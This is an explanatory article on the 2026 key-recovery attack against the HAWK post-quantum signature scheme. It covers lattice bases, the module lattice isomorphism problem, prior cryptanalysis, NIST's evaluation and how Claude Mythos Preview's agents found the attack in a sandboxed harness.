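# Claude Mythos Preview's key-recovery attack on the HAWK post-quantum signature scheme

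## How HAWK signs messages and what an attacker must solve

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that ten cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack that recovers HAWK's secret keys from its public keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work of finding the attack, in about 60 hours alongside one researcher. The attack roughly halves the dimension of the hardest computation needed to recover a key. This ruins HAWK's security margins, though its larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July and gave their reasons on the scheme's website, Hawk.

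### Signatures and the quantum threat

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender uses a secret key to compute the signature, a short string that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone can then use the matching public key to test whether the signature fits the message. Browsers run such a test whenever they open a secure web page, to make sure they have reached the genuine site. A forgery is a signature that passes the test but was made without the secret key. Key recovery is worse, because an attacker who works out the secret key from the public one can sign any message.

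Most digital signatures today use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve both in polynomial time (Jain, 2026, *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain*). This means that the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length, so longer keys add little security. No quantum computer that large exists yet, but changing the world's signatures takes years, and the US standards institute NIST has been collecting replacements. HAWK was one of nine candidates that NIST (2026) moved into the third round of its search for additional signature schemes, and the only one that uses lattices.

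### Good and bad bases of the same grid

A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of all the whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. The number of basis vectors is the lattice's rank, or dimension. The same lattice has infinitely many bases, and some are far more useful than others.

The points in the plane with whole-number coordinates form a square grid. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate it. So do (5, 3) and (8, 5), because 5·5 − 3·8 = 1, and any two whole-number vectors with determinant 1 or −1 generate the grid. The first basis is good because its vectors are short and at right angles, while the second is bad because its vectors are long and only about one degree apart.

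Suppose we want the grid point nearest to (0.4, 2.7). In the good basis, rounding each coordinate gives the correct answer, (0, 3), which is half a unit away. In the bad basis, the same target has coordinates −19.6 and 12.3, and rounding them to −20 and 12 gives the grid point (−4, 0), which is more than five units away. This error is easy to fix by hand in two dimensions, but nobody knows how to do so efficiently in a thousand. *Lattice cryptography* (van Woerden, 2023) describes the field's central idea as keeping a good basis secret and publishing a bad one.

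This recipe doesn't work directly on the plain grid of whole numbers, because everybody already knows the good basis. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, a talk about the scheme, describe the remedy in stages. The first stage is to apply a secret rotation to the grid, so that the unit vectors no longer lie along the axes. The rotated coordinates are awkward decimal numbers, so the second stage is to drop coordinates and publish the Gram matrix of the bad basis, which is the table of inner products of its vectors. A rotation changes no lengths or angles, so the Gram matrix is the same before and after it, and its entries are whole numbers because the unrotated basis vectors have whole-number coordinates.

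| | Good basis | Bad basis |
|---|---|---|
| First vector | (1, 0) | (5, 3) |
| Second vector | (0, 1) | (8, 5) |
| Gram matrix, first row | 1, 0 | 34, 55 |
| Gram matrix, second row | 0, 1 | 55, 89 |

The Gram matrix is enough to compute the length of any combination of the basis vectors. Adding x₁ times the first bad basis vector to x₂ times the second gives a vector with squared length 34x₁² + 110x₁x₂ + 89x₂². For x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −3, the squared length is 1, so that vector must be one of the hidden unit vectors.

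Two well-known problems arise here. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find a shortest nonzero vector of a given lattice. The lattice isomorphism problem (LIP) is to find the rotation that turns one given lattice into another. *Hawk*, the 2022 paper by Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues that introduced the scheme, restates LIP without rotations: given two Gram matrices Q and Q′ of the same lattice, find the whole-number change of basis U for which UᵀQU = Q′, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. For the square grid, Q′ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of U give the coordinates of the unit vectors in the basis for Q.

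This is quick in the plane. Subtracting the shorter basis vector from the longer one turns (8, 5) into (3, 2), then (5, 3) into (2, 1), and after five subtractions the pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Gram matrix alone is enough to choose each step. No comparable shortcut works in high dimensions, and all the LIP algorithms that van Woerden reviews rely on finding short vectors, including those designed specifically for the whole-number grid.

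### Polynomials in place of long lists of numbers

A Gram matrix in 1,024 dimensions has about a million entries, far too many for a practical public key. HAWK makes the key smaller by giving the grid extra algebraic structure. The numbers HAWK uses are polynomials in a symbol ζ, with whole-number coefficients and degree below n, where n is a power of two. They add and multiply in the usual way, except that ζⁿ = −1. Mathematicians call this system the ring of integers of a power-of-two cyclotomic field, because ζ behaves like a root of unity, a complex number that equals 1 when raised to some positive whole-number power.

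For instance, when n = 4, multiplying 1 + 2ζ³ by ζ² gives ζ² + 2ζ⁵, which equals −2ζ + ζ² because ζ⁵ = −ζ. The list of coefficients changes from (1, 0, 0, 2) to (0, −2, 1, 0). Multiplying by a power of ζ shifts the coefficients along the list, and any that pass the end return to the front with their sign flipped, so the vector's length stays the same.

A polynomial with n coefficients is a point in the n-dimensional grid, and a pair of polynomials is a point in the 2n-dimensional grid. HAWK uses pairs because the version of LIP for single polynomials could already be solved efficiently. A 2×2 matrix of polynomials represents a 2n×2n matrix of whole numbers, where shifting two of the columns produces all the others.

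Lengths can also be computed from the polynomials. Every polynomial f has a conjugate f\*, obtained by replacing ζ with 1/ζ, just as complex conjugation does for roots of unity. The constant term of f\*f is the sum of the squares of f's coefficients, which is the squared length of f. For f = 1 + 2ζ³, the conjugate is 1 − 2ζ and the product is 5 − 2ζ + 2ζ³, whose constant term is 5 = 1² + 2². For a matrix B of polynomials, B\* is the matrix with rows and columns swapped and every entry conjugated, and B\*B is the Gram matrix of B in this setting.

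### Making a key pair

Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025), in *HAWK*, the specification that NIST was evaluating, build a secret key from four polynomials f, g, F and G. The first two are random and small. Each coefficient is the sum of 2η random bits minus η, which gives a whole number between −η and η with values near zero the likeliest; η is 4 in HAWK-512. After some checks, among them that the pair (f, g) is not too short, the key generator looks for F and G with

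fG − gF = 1.

Sometimes no solution exists, and key generation starts again. Otherwise, it subtracts a suitable multiple of (f, g) from (F, G) to make that pair short too. The secret key B is the matrix with rows (f, F) and (g, G), so its determinant is 1, and the public key is Q = B\*B. The bad basis from the plane is a toy version of such a key, with f = 5, g = 3, F = 8, G = 5 and determinant 5·5 − 3·8 = 1.

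Both keys can be stored compactly. Q has four entries, but two are conjugates of each other, and because the determinant of Q is 1, the second diagonal entry can be computed from the others. The first diagonal entry equals its own conjugate, so only half its coefficients are needed. For HAWK-512, this leaves 768 coefficients instead of a million matrix entries, and they fit into 1,024 bytes. The 184-byte secret key contains a hash of the public key, the parities (even or odd) of the coefficients of F and G, and a 24-byte random seed from which the signer regenerates f and g.

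### Signing and checking

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string whose value nobody can control. HAWK uses one to turn the message into a target, and a signature proves that the signer could find a grid point close to that target.

1. Hash the message together with the hash of the public key, add a fresh random string (the salt), and hash again. The result h consists of 2n bits, which serve as the coefficients of two polynomials.
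2. Compute Bh and keep only the parity of each coefficient. Call this t.
3. Draw a random short vector x whose coefficients have the parities in t, even where t has a 0 and odd where it has a 1. The probabilities follow a bell curve around zero, a discrete Gaussian.
4. Compute w = B⁻¹x. Since x and Bh have the same parities, so do w and h.
5. Flip the sign of w if a fixed rule requires it, compute s = (h − w)/2, and publish the salt and the second half of s.

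To check the signature, the verifier recomputes h from the message, the public key and the salt, then recovers the missing half of s by rounding a formula that contains only public quantities. The verifier then computes w = h − 2s. The main test is whether Bw is short, which the verifier can check without knowing B because the squared length of Bw is the constant term of w\*Qw. For HAWK-512, the limit on this squared length is about 8,317. An honest signer's vector has a squared length of about 6,690 on average, so the signer rarely has to start again.

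With the toy key, suppose the hash gives h = (1, 0). Then Bh = (5, 3), both odd, and the signer might draw x = (−1, 1). Multiplying by B⁻¹ gives w = (−13, 8), which has the same parities as h, and s = (7, −4). The verifier computes h − 2s = (−13, 8) and finds the squared length 34·169 − 110·104 + 89·64 = 2. A forger without the key might try w = (1, 0), which also has the right parities, but its squared length is 34. Trial and error would soon find (−3, 2), whose squared length is also 2, because there are only two numbers to vary, but it is hopeless with 1,024.

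The bell curve in the third step is meant to keep signatures from revealing B. If the signer always took the smallest x with the right parities, the published vectors would fill a box skewed by B⁻¹, and anyone who collected enough signatures could work out B from the box's edges. A bell curve in many dimensions is round and has no edges. Ducas and colleagues chose its width to guard against such learning attacks.

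### What counts as a stolen key

An attacker can forge signatures with any matrix B′ that satisfies B′\*B′ = Q, not only the signer's own B. The attacker runs the five steps with B′ in place of B. The resulting w passes the test because the verifier measures it using only Q, and B′w has the same length as Bw whenever both matrices give the same Q. The forged signatures also match real ones statistically because the bell curve is round. In the toy example, the matrix with rows (−3, −5) and (5, 8) is such a key. It is B after a quarter turn, and its Gram matrix again has the entries 34, 55 and 89.

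In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the paper that sets out the 2026 attack, Straznickas and Weis define key recovery as finding any B′ over the ring with B′\*B′ = Q, and call two keys equivalent if they share a public key. Finding such a B′ is an instance of module-LIP, the lattice isomorphism problem for lattices with the polynomial structure. Bos and colleagues apply a stricter standard when they estimate their scheme's security, and count it as broken once an attacker has a single vector of length 1. They also note that an integer matrix of size 2n with no polynomial structure could sign just as well.

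An attacker could also try to forge a signature without learning any key. This requires finding a vector w that has the same parities as h and is shorter than the verifier's limit. Although w need not be as short as possible, Bos and colleagues set the limit so that, by their estimates, forging is at least as hard as recovering the key. They also prove that anyone who can forge HAWK signatures, even with the help of many genuine ones, can solve a certain short-vector problem, but they do not prove the converse. The July 2026 attack recovers the key itself and needs only Q.

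### Three sizes

The number in each version's name is n.

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | challenge for cryptanalysts | real use, NIST level I | real use, NIST level V |
| Intended security | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits |
| Dimension of the grid (2n) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Secret key | 96 bytes | 184 bytes | 360 bytes |
| Public key | 450 bytes | 1,024 bytes | 2,440 bytes |
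| Signature | 249 bytes | 555 bytes | 1,221 bytes |

Bos and colleagues included HAWK-256 as a target that is too weak for use but still takes real effort to break. The other two parameter sets were competitive designs. By Jain's figures, the smallest version of ML-DSA, the lattice signature scheme that NIST has already standardised, needs 1,312 bytes for a public key and 2,420 for a signature. HAWK-512 needs well under half that space for the two combined.

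The closer rival is Falcon, another compact lattice scheme, which NIST has selected. Falcon's signer has to draw from a bell curve over a complicated lattice, which requires high-precision floating-point arithmetic that is hard to do quickly and safely on small chips. HAWK's signer draws from a bell curve over the whole-number grid, one coefficient at a time, using two fixed tables and only integer arithmetic. In tests of the 2022 version on a desktop processor, Ducas and colleagues measured 50 microseconds per signature for HAWK and 193 for Falcon. When neither program used floating-point hardware, the times were 168 and 2,449 microseconds. HAWK-512 can run in 14 kilobytes of memory. However, Falcon's public keys are slightly smaller, and in the portable versions of the two programs Falcon checked signatures about three times faster.

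### How hard the lattice problem is

The standard tool for finding short vectors is lattice reduction, which improves a bad basis step by step. BKZ, the benchmark algorithm for HAWK, works through the basis in blocks of β consecutive vectors. For each block, it projects away the directions of all the earlier vectors, which leaves a lattice of dimension β. It solves SVP in that lattice, inserts the solution into the basis and moves one position along. One pass over the whole basis is called a tour. A larger blocksize β produces shorter vectors but makes each SVP instance harder to solve. Theoretical papers often count calls to an SVP oracle, an imagined subroutine that solves SVP exactly, and estimate the computation needed for those calls afterwards.

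HAWK's grid has an oddity that helps the attacker. In a typical lattice of dimension 1,024 with the same density of points, a shortest vector would have a length of nearly 8. In the whole-number grid it has length 1, and unusually short vectors are easier to find. If d is the dimension of the grid, only a part of a unit vector survives in the last block of BKZ, with a length of about √(β/d). BKZ finds the vector once that remnant is shorter than anything else it would expect there, which Ducas and colleagues express, in the limiting case, as

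√(β/d) ≈ (β/2πe)^((2β − d − 1)/(2β − 2)).

If β is a fixed fraction of d, the left-hand side stays constant as d grows. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero when that fraction is below one half, because the exponent is negative, and grows when it is above one half. An attacker therefore needs a blocksize of about half the grid's dimension, or roughly n for HAWK-n. The designers' more careful simulation gives 452 for HAWK-512.

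Ducas and colleagues checked the rule on grids small enough to attack. Up to about 80 dimensions, LLL, the oldest fast reduction method, was sufficient. Above that, the required blocksize rose by about one for every two added dimensions. The shortest vector in the basis shrank gradually from tour to tour and then dropped suddenly to length 1. This is why key generation checks that (f, g) is not too short. The public key gives an attacker a basis that contains a vector as long as (f, g), and the designers wanted that basis to be no better than what BKZ would have produced just before the drop.

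The remaining factor is the computation needed to solve SVP in dimension β. The fastest known method for large β is sieving, which starts with an enormous list of lattice vectors and subtracts them from one another to find shorter ones. The difference of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either only if the angle between them is below 60 degrees. In high dimension, almost all pairs of random vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the share of useful pairs falls exponentially as the dimension grows, so the list has to grow exponentially to compensate. Bos and colleagues estimate that sieving for HAWK-512 would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory.

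A common rule of thumb for the running time is 2^(0.292β) steps, so every three or four extra dimensions double the work. Blocksize 200 takes about 2⁵⁸ steps and blocksize 400 about 2¹¹⁷. An attack that halves the dimension therefore reduces the work to about its square root.

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ operations and about 18 seconds for 2⁶⁴. NIST's security levels I and V correspond to the work of guessing a 128-bit and a 256-bit key, respectively, for the standard cipher AES. Because the figure depends on the best known attack, the discovery of a better one can lower it suddenly.

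HAWK's security analysis relied in particular on the assumption that the lattice of polynomial pairs could be treated as a plain grid in 2n dimensions. Bos and colleagues assumed this because they knew of no way to exploit the polynomial structure in lattice reduction. Their experiments supported the assumption within the range they tested, since lattice reduction recovered keys with and without the structure at practically the same blocksize.

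## 2022 to May 2026: what was known about HAWK's security

HAWK's security relied on the hardness of two problems that cryptographers had hardly studied when its designers published it in 2022. Recovering a key means solving the module lattice isomorphism problem (module-LIP), and the proof that forgery is hard depends on the one-more shortest vector problem (omSVP). Over the next four years, researchers solved module-LIP in number systems close to HAWK's, broke the original definition of omSVP, and showed that one extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice would halve its bits of security. None of these results gave a faster way to recover a HAWK key.

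### The 2022 design enters NIST's competition

LIP itself was new to signatures. HAWK grew out of a general framework by Ducas and van Woerden, which had its own security proof. HAWK signs with a narrower bell curve than that framework allowed. Bos and colleagues explain that the designers therefore had to give up the framework's proof, and they relied on omSVP instead.

In omSVP, an attacker has the public key and can request any number of random short lattice vectors, much as a real attacker can collect signatures. The attacker wins by producing another short vector that isn't an obvious transformation of one already received. Multiplying by a power of ζ counts as obvious, since it only shifts coefficients and flips signs. Fehr and Huang (2023) proved that anyone who can forge HAWK signatures can win this game, even if the forger has a quantum computer. Their proof treats the hash function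 as perfectly random, a common idealisation.

The designers acknowledge a gap in the proof, because omSVP is easy with HAWK's actual key sizes. Anyone can write down the vector with coordinates (1, 0), whose hidden counterpart is (f, g). In HAWK-512, the squared length of (f, g) averages about 2,048, well below the limit of 8,317 for a signature. Larger keys would close the gap, but Bos and colleagues chose to keep the keys small. They treat the proof as evidence that the design is sound and rely on lattice-reduction experiments to set the parameters. Solving omSVP is also not enough to forge a signature, because a forger needs a short vector whose parities match the hash of a message, which is 1,024 bits long in HAWK-512.

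NIST issued its call for additional signatures in September 2022. Two of the three signature schemes it had already chosen use lattices, so it mainly wanted schemes that would stay secure after a breakthrough against lattices. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), a new lattice scheme had to beat both ML-DSA and Falcon on at least one measure of performance. HAWK met this requirement with its 555-byte signatures, compared with 666 bytes for Falcon. NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023, and 40 passed the initial screening. In October 2024, it advanced 14 of them, including HAWK, to the second round.

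### A proof for the plain grid

The claim that BKZ needs a blocksize of about half the grid's dimension began as a heuristic backed by experiments. In *Provable lattice reduction of Zⁿ with blocksize n/2*, Ducas (2023) proved a version of it for a slightly different algorithm. This algorithm finds the hidden unit vectors of a rotated whole-number grid of dimension d from any basis of the grid, using polynomially many calls to an SVP oracle in dimension at most d/2 + 1.

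When d = 2k + 1, the algorithm splits the basis into k front vectors and k + 1 back vectors, then repeats two steps.

1. Rearrange the first k + 1 vectors so that the last of them sticks out as far as possible from the other k. The volume that all k + 1 span stays the same, so the volume that the front k span gets smaller.
2. Project the back k + 1 vectors at right angles to the front ones, and make the first of them as short as possible.

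Each step solves SVP in dimension k + 1. The squared volume of the front block is always a whole number, and once it reaches 1, the front vectors must generate a rotated copy of the k-dimensional grid. The algorithm can then solve the two halves separately.

Ducas shows that the front volume cannot get stuck above 1. As long as it exceeds 1, the second step finds a projected vector with squared length at most 1 − 1/d. When the first step runs again, it stretches the vector in that position to a length of at least 1, so the front volume shrinks to at most √(1 − 1/d) times its previous value. After a preliminary run of LLL, the number of rounds grows at most like d³.

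In three dimensions, for example, suppose the front block is the single vector (1, 1, 1), with squared volume 3. The part of (1, 0, 0) at right angles to it has squared length 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and no grid vector has a shorter nonzero projection. These two vectors generate the same lattice as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the algorithm can move (1, 0, 0) to the front. This reduces the front volume to 1 and leaves only a two-dimensional grid.

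HAWK's grid has dimension 2n, so the theorem calls for SVP in dimension n + 1. For HAWK-512 this is 513, which is worse than the designers' estimate of 452 for ordinary BKZ. Straznickas and Weis also note that the algorithm alone gives no attack on HAWK. Nor did it improve the best proven running time for the plain grid, because earlier work had already reached 2^(d/2) by another method. Ducas valued it for a theoretical reason. Earlier proofs that block reduction finds a shortest vector required that vector to be much shorter than any independent one, so they didn't cover the whole-number grid, which has d equally short independent vectors. The algorithm became useful against HAWK only in 2026, when an attacker could apply it to a lattice of half the rank.

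### Attacks in other number systems

Ducas's algorithm does not use HAWK's polynomial structure. In separate work, researchers tried to exploit that structure, starting from the top-left entry of the public key, q = f\*f + g\*g. An attacker who recovers f and g can compute F and G from the rest of Q with simple algebra.

The difficulty of finding f and g depends on the number system. In a totally real field, every way of replacing the abstract symbols with ordinary numbers gives real numbers. For instance, a symbol whose square is 2 can stand for 1.414… or −1.414…, both real. Conjugation changes nothing in such a field, so the equation becomes q = f² + g², which factors as (f + gi)(f − gi), where i² = −1. Finding f and g then means finding one number, f + gi, whose product with its conjugate is public. Gentry and Szydlo had shown in 2002 how to recover a hidden number from such a product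 and the set of the number's multiples.

*Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP in Totally Real Number Fields* (Mureau, Pellet-Mary and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to solve rank-2 module-LIP in polynomial time over totally real fields. Its algorithm relied on an unproven assumption about how often certain quantities are prime. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave a deterministic algorithm with a full proof that does not need the assumption.

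HAWK's ζ can stand only for complex numbers. Its field contains i, so an attacker can split f into a₁ + a₂i and g into a₃ + a₄i, where the four new unknowns come from the field's real part. The equation then becomes

q = a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄².

Writing a number as a sum of four squares allows far more solutions than writing it as a sum of two. For example, the whole number 101 can be written as a sum of two squares in 8 ways and as a sum of four in 816, counting different orders and signs separately. In HAWK's field, the list of candidates is almost certainly too long to search.

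A sum of four squares can be factored using quaternions. These numbers include three separate square roots of −1, called i, j and k, and the order of multiplication matters, since ij = k but ji = −k. Chevignard, Mureau and colleagues (2025) turned HAWK key recovery into a problem about quaternions in *A reduction from Hawk to the principal ideal problem*. An ideal is a set closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the number system. A principal ideal consists of all the multiples of one element, such as the multiples of 6. Given that 12 and 18 generate this set, it is easy to recover 6 as their greatest common divisor, but the same task becomes hard in large number systems. Solving a version of it in the right quaternion algebra would reveal a HAWK key.

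The reduction is fast, but it needs some special elements of the algebra as advice. An attacker would have to find these only once per parameter set, since they don't depend on the key. The bigger obstacle was that nobody had an efficient algorithm for the quaternion problem itself. Gentry and Szydlo's method works where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and in 2025 van Gent and Pulles called extending it to quaternions an open question. Chevignard and colleagues also built a lattice from the public key in which the secret is a shortest vector, but its rank is 2n, no smaller than that of the lattice attackers already had.

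Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, extended the attack on totally real fields to every field with at least one real embedding. A real embedding is a way to represent the field's elements as real numbers while preserving addition and multiplication. The field generated by a cube root of 2 has one, because one of the three cube roots is real. In general their algorithm needs a quantum computer and a mild heuristic assumption, but such an attack would still break a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It doesn't apply to HAWK, because HAWK's field has no real embedding.

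In their June 2025 talk, van Gent and Pulles said HAWK had "dodged two bullets". Using pairs had protected it from Gentry and Szydlo's algorithm, and the lack of a real embedding had protected it from the newer attacks. There was also some positive evidence for HAWK's security. Van Gent (2025) examined whether an attacker could use the genus, an easily computed invariant of a lattice. So many different module lattices share HAWK's genus that an attack based on the genus alone seems infeasible.

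### A new symmetry breaks omSVP

An automorphism, or symmetry, of a lattice is a map that carries the lattice onto itself and preserves lengths. Multiplication by ζ is an automorphism of HAWK's lattice that anyone can apply. Luo and colleagues found another, which they call a weak symplectic automorphism. It sends a hidden short vector (z₁, z₂) to (z₂\*, −z₁\*), which is equally short.

The attacker can apply the map even though z₁ and z₂ are hidden. If x₁ and x₂ are the vector's public coordinates, the new vector has coordinates Q⁻¹(x₂\*, −x₁\*). This works because B has determinant 1, so its inverse contains the same four polynomials as B, with two swapped and two negated.

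In the toy example from the previous section, the signer released w = (−13, 8), whose hidden counterpart is (−1, 1). Swapping the coordinates and negating one gives (8, 13). Multiplying this by the inverse of Q, which has rows (89, −55) and (−55, 34), gives (−3, 2), whose hidden counterpart is (1, 1). A forger could have found the same vector by trial and error, but this method takes one multiplication and works equally well in 1,024 dimensions.

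An attacker could therefore win the original omSVP by requesting one vector and applying the map. This still didn't let the attacker forge signatures, because the new vector helps only if some message hashes to its parities. Luo and colleagues said they had no attack on HAWK. The designers responded by adding the map to the list of obvious transformations in version 1.1 of the specification, in February 2025. Bos and colleagues calculated that the change barely affected the strength of their proof, and asked for a fuller study of the new technique.

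Luo and colleagues had shown that a symplectic automorphism of the right kind would turn the quaternion problem back into one that Gentry and Szydlo's method can solve. An attacker can compute such a map from the public key in a totally real field. In HAWK's field, however, the map that anyone can compute also conjugates the coordinates, which turns multiplication by ζ into multiplication by 1/ζ. It preserves the grid of whole-number coefficients but not the polynomial structure. The argument requires both, so this map did not lead to the key either.

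### What one more symmetry would be worth

If the designers had overlooked one symmetry, there could be others. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, a 2025 paper by van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles, examines how much another symmetry would help an attacker.

A whole-number grid of dimension d has 2ᵈ·d! automorphisms, because any reordering of the axes with any choice of signs is a symmetry. Anyone with the secret key can list them, but from the public key alone, people knew how to compute only the powers of ζ, the symplectic map and their combinations. Van Gent and Pulles call these 4n automorphisms (2,048 for HAWK-512) trivial.

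Their theorem shows that an attacker who knows a single nontrivial automorphism can construct, in polynomial time, a lattice of rank at most n, half the rank of HAWK's lattice. Under the usual heuristics, BKZ with a blocksize of n/2 + 1 then finds a short vector in this smaller lattice, which the attacker can use to recover a working key. Without the automorphism, the blocksize would need to be about n, so knowing it would cut 128 bits of security to about 64.

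#### From a symmetry to a smaller lattice

The simplest case is an involution, a symmetry σ that is its own inverse. σ fixes some lattice vectors and reverses the direction of others. Each set is a lattice that the attacker can compute with linear algebra. The two ranks add up to 2n, so at least one lattice has rank n or less.

The smaller lattice must also contain a very short vector, because the shortest vector in either lattice has length at most √2. In the hidden coordinates, σ either fixes an axis, reverses it, or swaps it with another axis. A fixed axis contributes a unit vector to the fixed lattice, and a reversed axis contributes one to the reversed lattice. A swapped pair contributes a vector such as (1, 1) to one lattice and (1, −1) to the other, both of length √2.

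None of the trivial automorphisms works for this. Apart from the identity, the only one that is its own inverse is multiplication by −1. It reverses every vector, so the fixed lattice contains only zero and the reversed lattice is the whole grid.

Other nontrivial automorphisms need some preparation. Suppose some power of σ has order p, where p is an odd prime, so applying it p times gives the identity. That power moves some axes in cycles of length p and leaves any others in place, up to sign. Since p doesn't divide 2n, a power of two, at least one axis stays in place, and a similar pair of lattices works. If some power of σ equals −1, the attacker first combines σ with each of the 4n trivial automorphisms in turn. These can carry any hidden unit vector to any other, so at least one combination fixes a unit vector. No power of that combination can equal −1, because −1 fixes no unit vector.

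#### From a short vector to a key

A hidden unit vector is enough to build an equivalent key. The vector and its symplectic image form the two columns of a matrix whose inverse is that key.

A vector of length √2 requires one more step. It is the difference of two unit vectors, and some trivial automorphism carries the first to the second. If the attacker applies this automorphism repeatedly to the difference and adds up the results, everything cancels except twice a unit vector. They don't know which automorphism to use, but there are few enough to try them all.

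The toy signature is short enough to show this. Adding (−13, 8) to its symplectic image (−3, 2) gives (−16, 10). Half of that is (−8, 5), whose squared length is 34·64 − 110·40 + 89·25 = 1. The symplectic image of (−8, 5) is (5, −3). Inverting the matrix whose columns are these two vectors gives a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (5, 8), whose Gram matrix again has entries 34, 55 and 89. A real HAWK-512 signature would not reveal the key this way, because its vector has a squared length of about 6,690 instead of 2.

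#### The question the theorem left open

Some nontrivial automorphisms would help an attacker far more than the theorem guarantees. A random reordering of 1,024 axes has only seven or eight cycles on average, and the fixed lattice has at most one dimension per cycle, so finding its shortest vector would take almost no time. But van Gent and Pulles thought it unreasonable to expect an attacker to find a random automorphism. One that an attacker did find would more likely be highly structured, like the symplectic map.

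For plain grids, Jiang, Wang and colleagues proved in *Exploiting the Symmetry of Zⁿ* (2025) that finding an automorphism beyond the obvious ones is as hard as solving the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP). The result does not settle whether the same is true for HAWK, because HAWK's public key contains extra structure. The symplectic map, for example, is a symmetry that can be computed from this structure without solving LIP.

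Van Gent and Pulles read their theorem mainly as reassurance. If another automorphism were easy to find, HAWK's keys would be much easier to recover than anyone believed, so they took the apparent difficulty of key recovery as evidence that automorphisms are hard to find. The theorem also supported the new definition of omSVP, since any further symmetry that was easy to compute would break more than omSVP. But this reasoning assumes that key recovery is hard, which was in doubt, and they acknowledged that module-LIP might be easier than people assumed. They ended their June 2025 talk with two possibilities, that either nobody can feasibly find another automorphism and HAWK is secure, or somebody finds one, as happened in the July 2026 attack, and HAWK is not secure.

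### NIST's judgement in May 2026

On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST kept nine of the 14 second-round candidates, including HAWK, the only lattice scheme left. HAWK suits small devices, but an attacker may be able to measure such a device's power consumption while it signs. Bos and colleagues cite 2024 experiments that used such measurements to attack HAWK's reference software, along with low-overhead countermeasures that stopped those particular attacks.

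NIST gave its reasons in a status report, Internal Report 8610. In the passages that Straznickas and Weis quote, NIST judged that the earlier attacks on module-LIP "currently appear inapplicable" to the kind of number field that HAWK uses. It also encouraged further analysis of HAWK's assumptions, particularly module-LIP over cyclotomic fields. The judgement was fair because each published attack needed a real embedding, a quaternion algorithm that nobody had, or an automorphism that nobody could compute. However, Straznickas and Weis later pointed out that the algebraic attacks had used only one symmetry of the number field, complex conjugation, although HAWK's field has others.

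The status report also said that a primary challenge for both HAWK and SQIsign, a scheme based on elliptic curves, was to better understand their "relatively novel security assumptions". In the public mailing list thread for NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson took this to mean that NIST was unlikely to standardise either scheme without another round of evaluation. Daniel Apon replied that the work seemed to fall to the international research community, with NIST as the judge. NIST expected the third round to last about two years. Researchers at Imperial College posted a preprint on HAWK the following month, and Anthropic published its attack the month after that.

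## Before June 2026: how the model found the attack

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 but has not said when the model found it. It describes about 60 hours of work within a single week, during which copies of Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the published research, found a symmetry of the kind that van Gent and Pulles had shown would weaken HAWK, and wrote a program that uses it to recover keys. Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from a few paragraphs in Anthropic's announcement and a short disclosure at the end of the paper by Straznickas and Weis.

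### The model and its tools

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted it because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outside users first got access through Project Glasswing, a security initiative Anthropic launched with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies (Anthropic, 2026). In June, those users began to receive a successor, Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). The older Preview version found the HAWK attack.

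Some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found earlier were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption and signatures. Those were programming mistakes, which a patch can fix without changing the algorithm. HAWK's weakness is in its mathematics, so even an implementation without bugs has it.

An Anthropic researcher ran the model on HAWK in a harness, the software that passes instructions to a model, executes its commands and returns the results. The harness resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but let several agents work together. Each agent was a copy of the model that worked through a task step by step and ran programs along the way. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with Python, the mathematics system Sage and access to published cryptography papers.

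Anthropic only outlines the order of the work. The agents began with an extensive literature review, then did mathematical reasoning and computational experiments. Once they had an attack, they built a pipeline that ran it from start to finish, which let the operator judge it without following every line of the proof.

The literature review probably shaped everything that followed. An agent that had read van Gent and Pulles's theorem and Ducas's algorithm knew what kind of object to look for and what to do once it found one. The experiments were useful because HAWK can be shrunk to toy sizes. The program Anthropic later released recovers a key at n = 16 in under a second, so an agent could test a conjecture about the lattice almost immediately.

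### Two agents and one idea

Anthropic recounts just one episode from the search. Two of the agents began looking into the idea that became the key to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other carried on and found a way to make it work. They kept exchanging messages until they agreed they had an effective attack.

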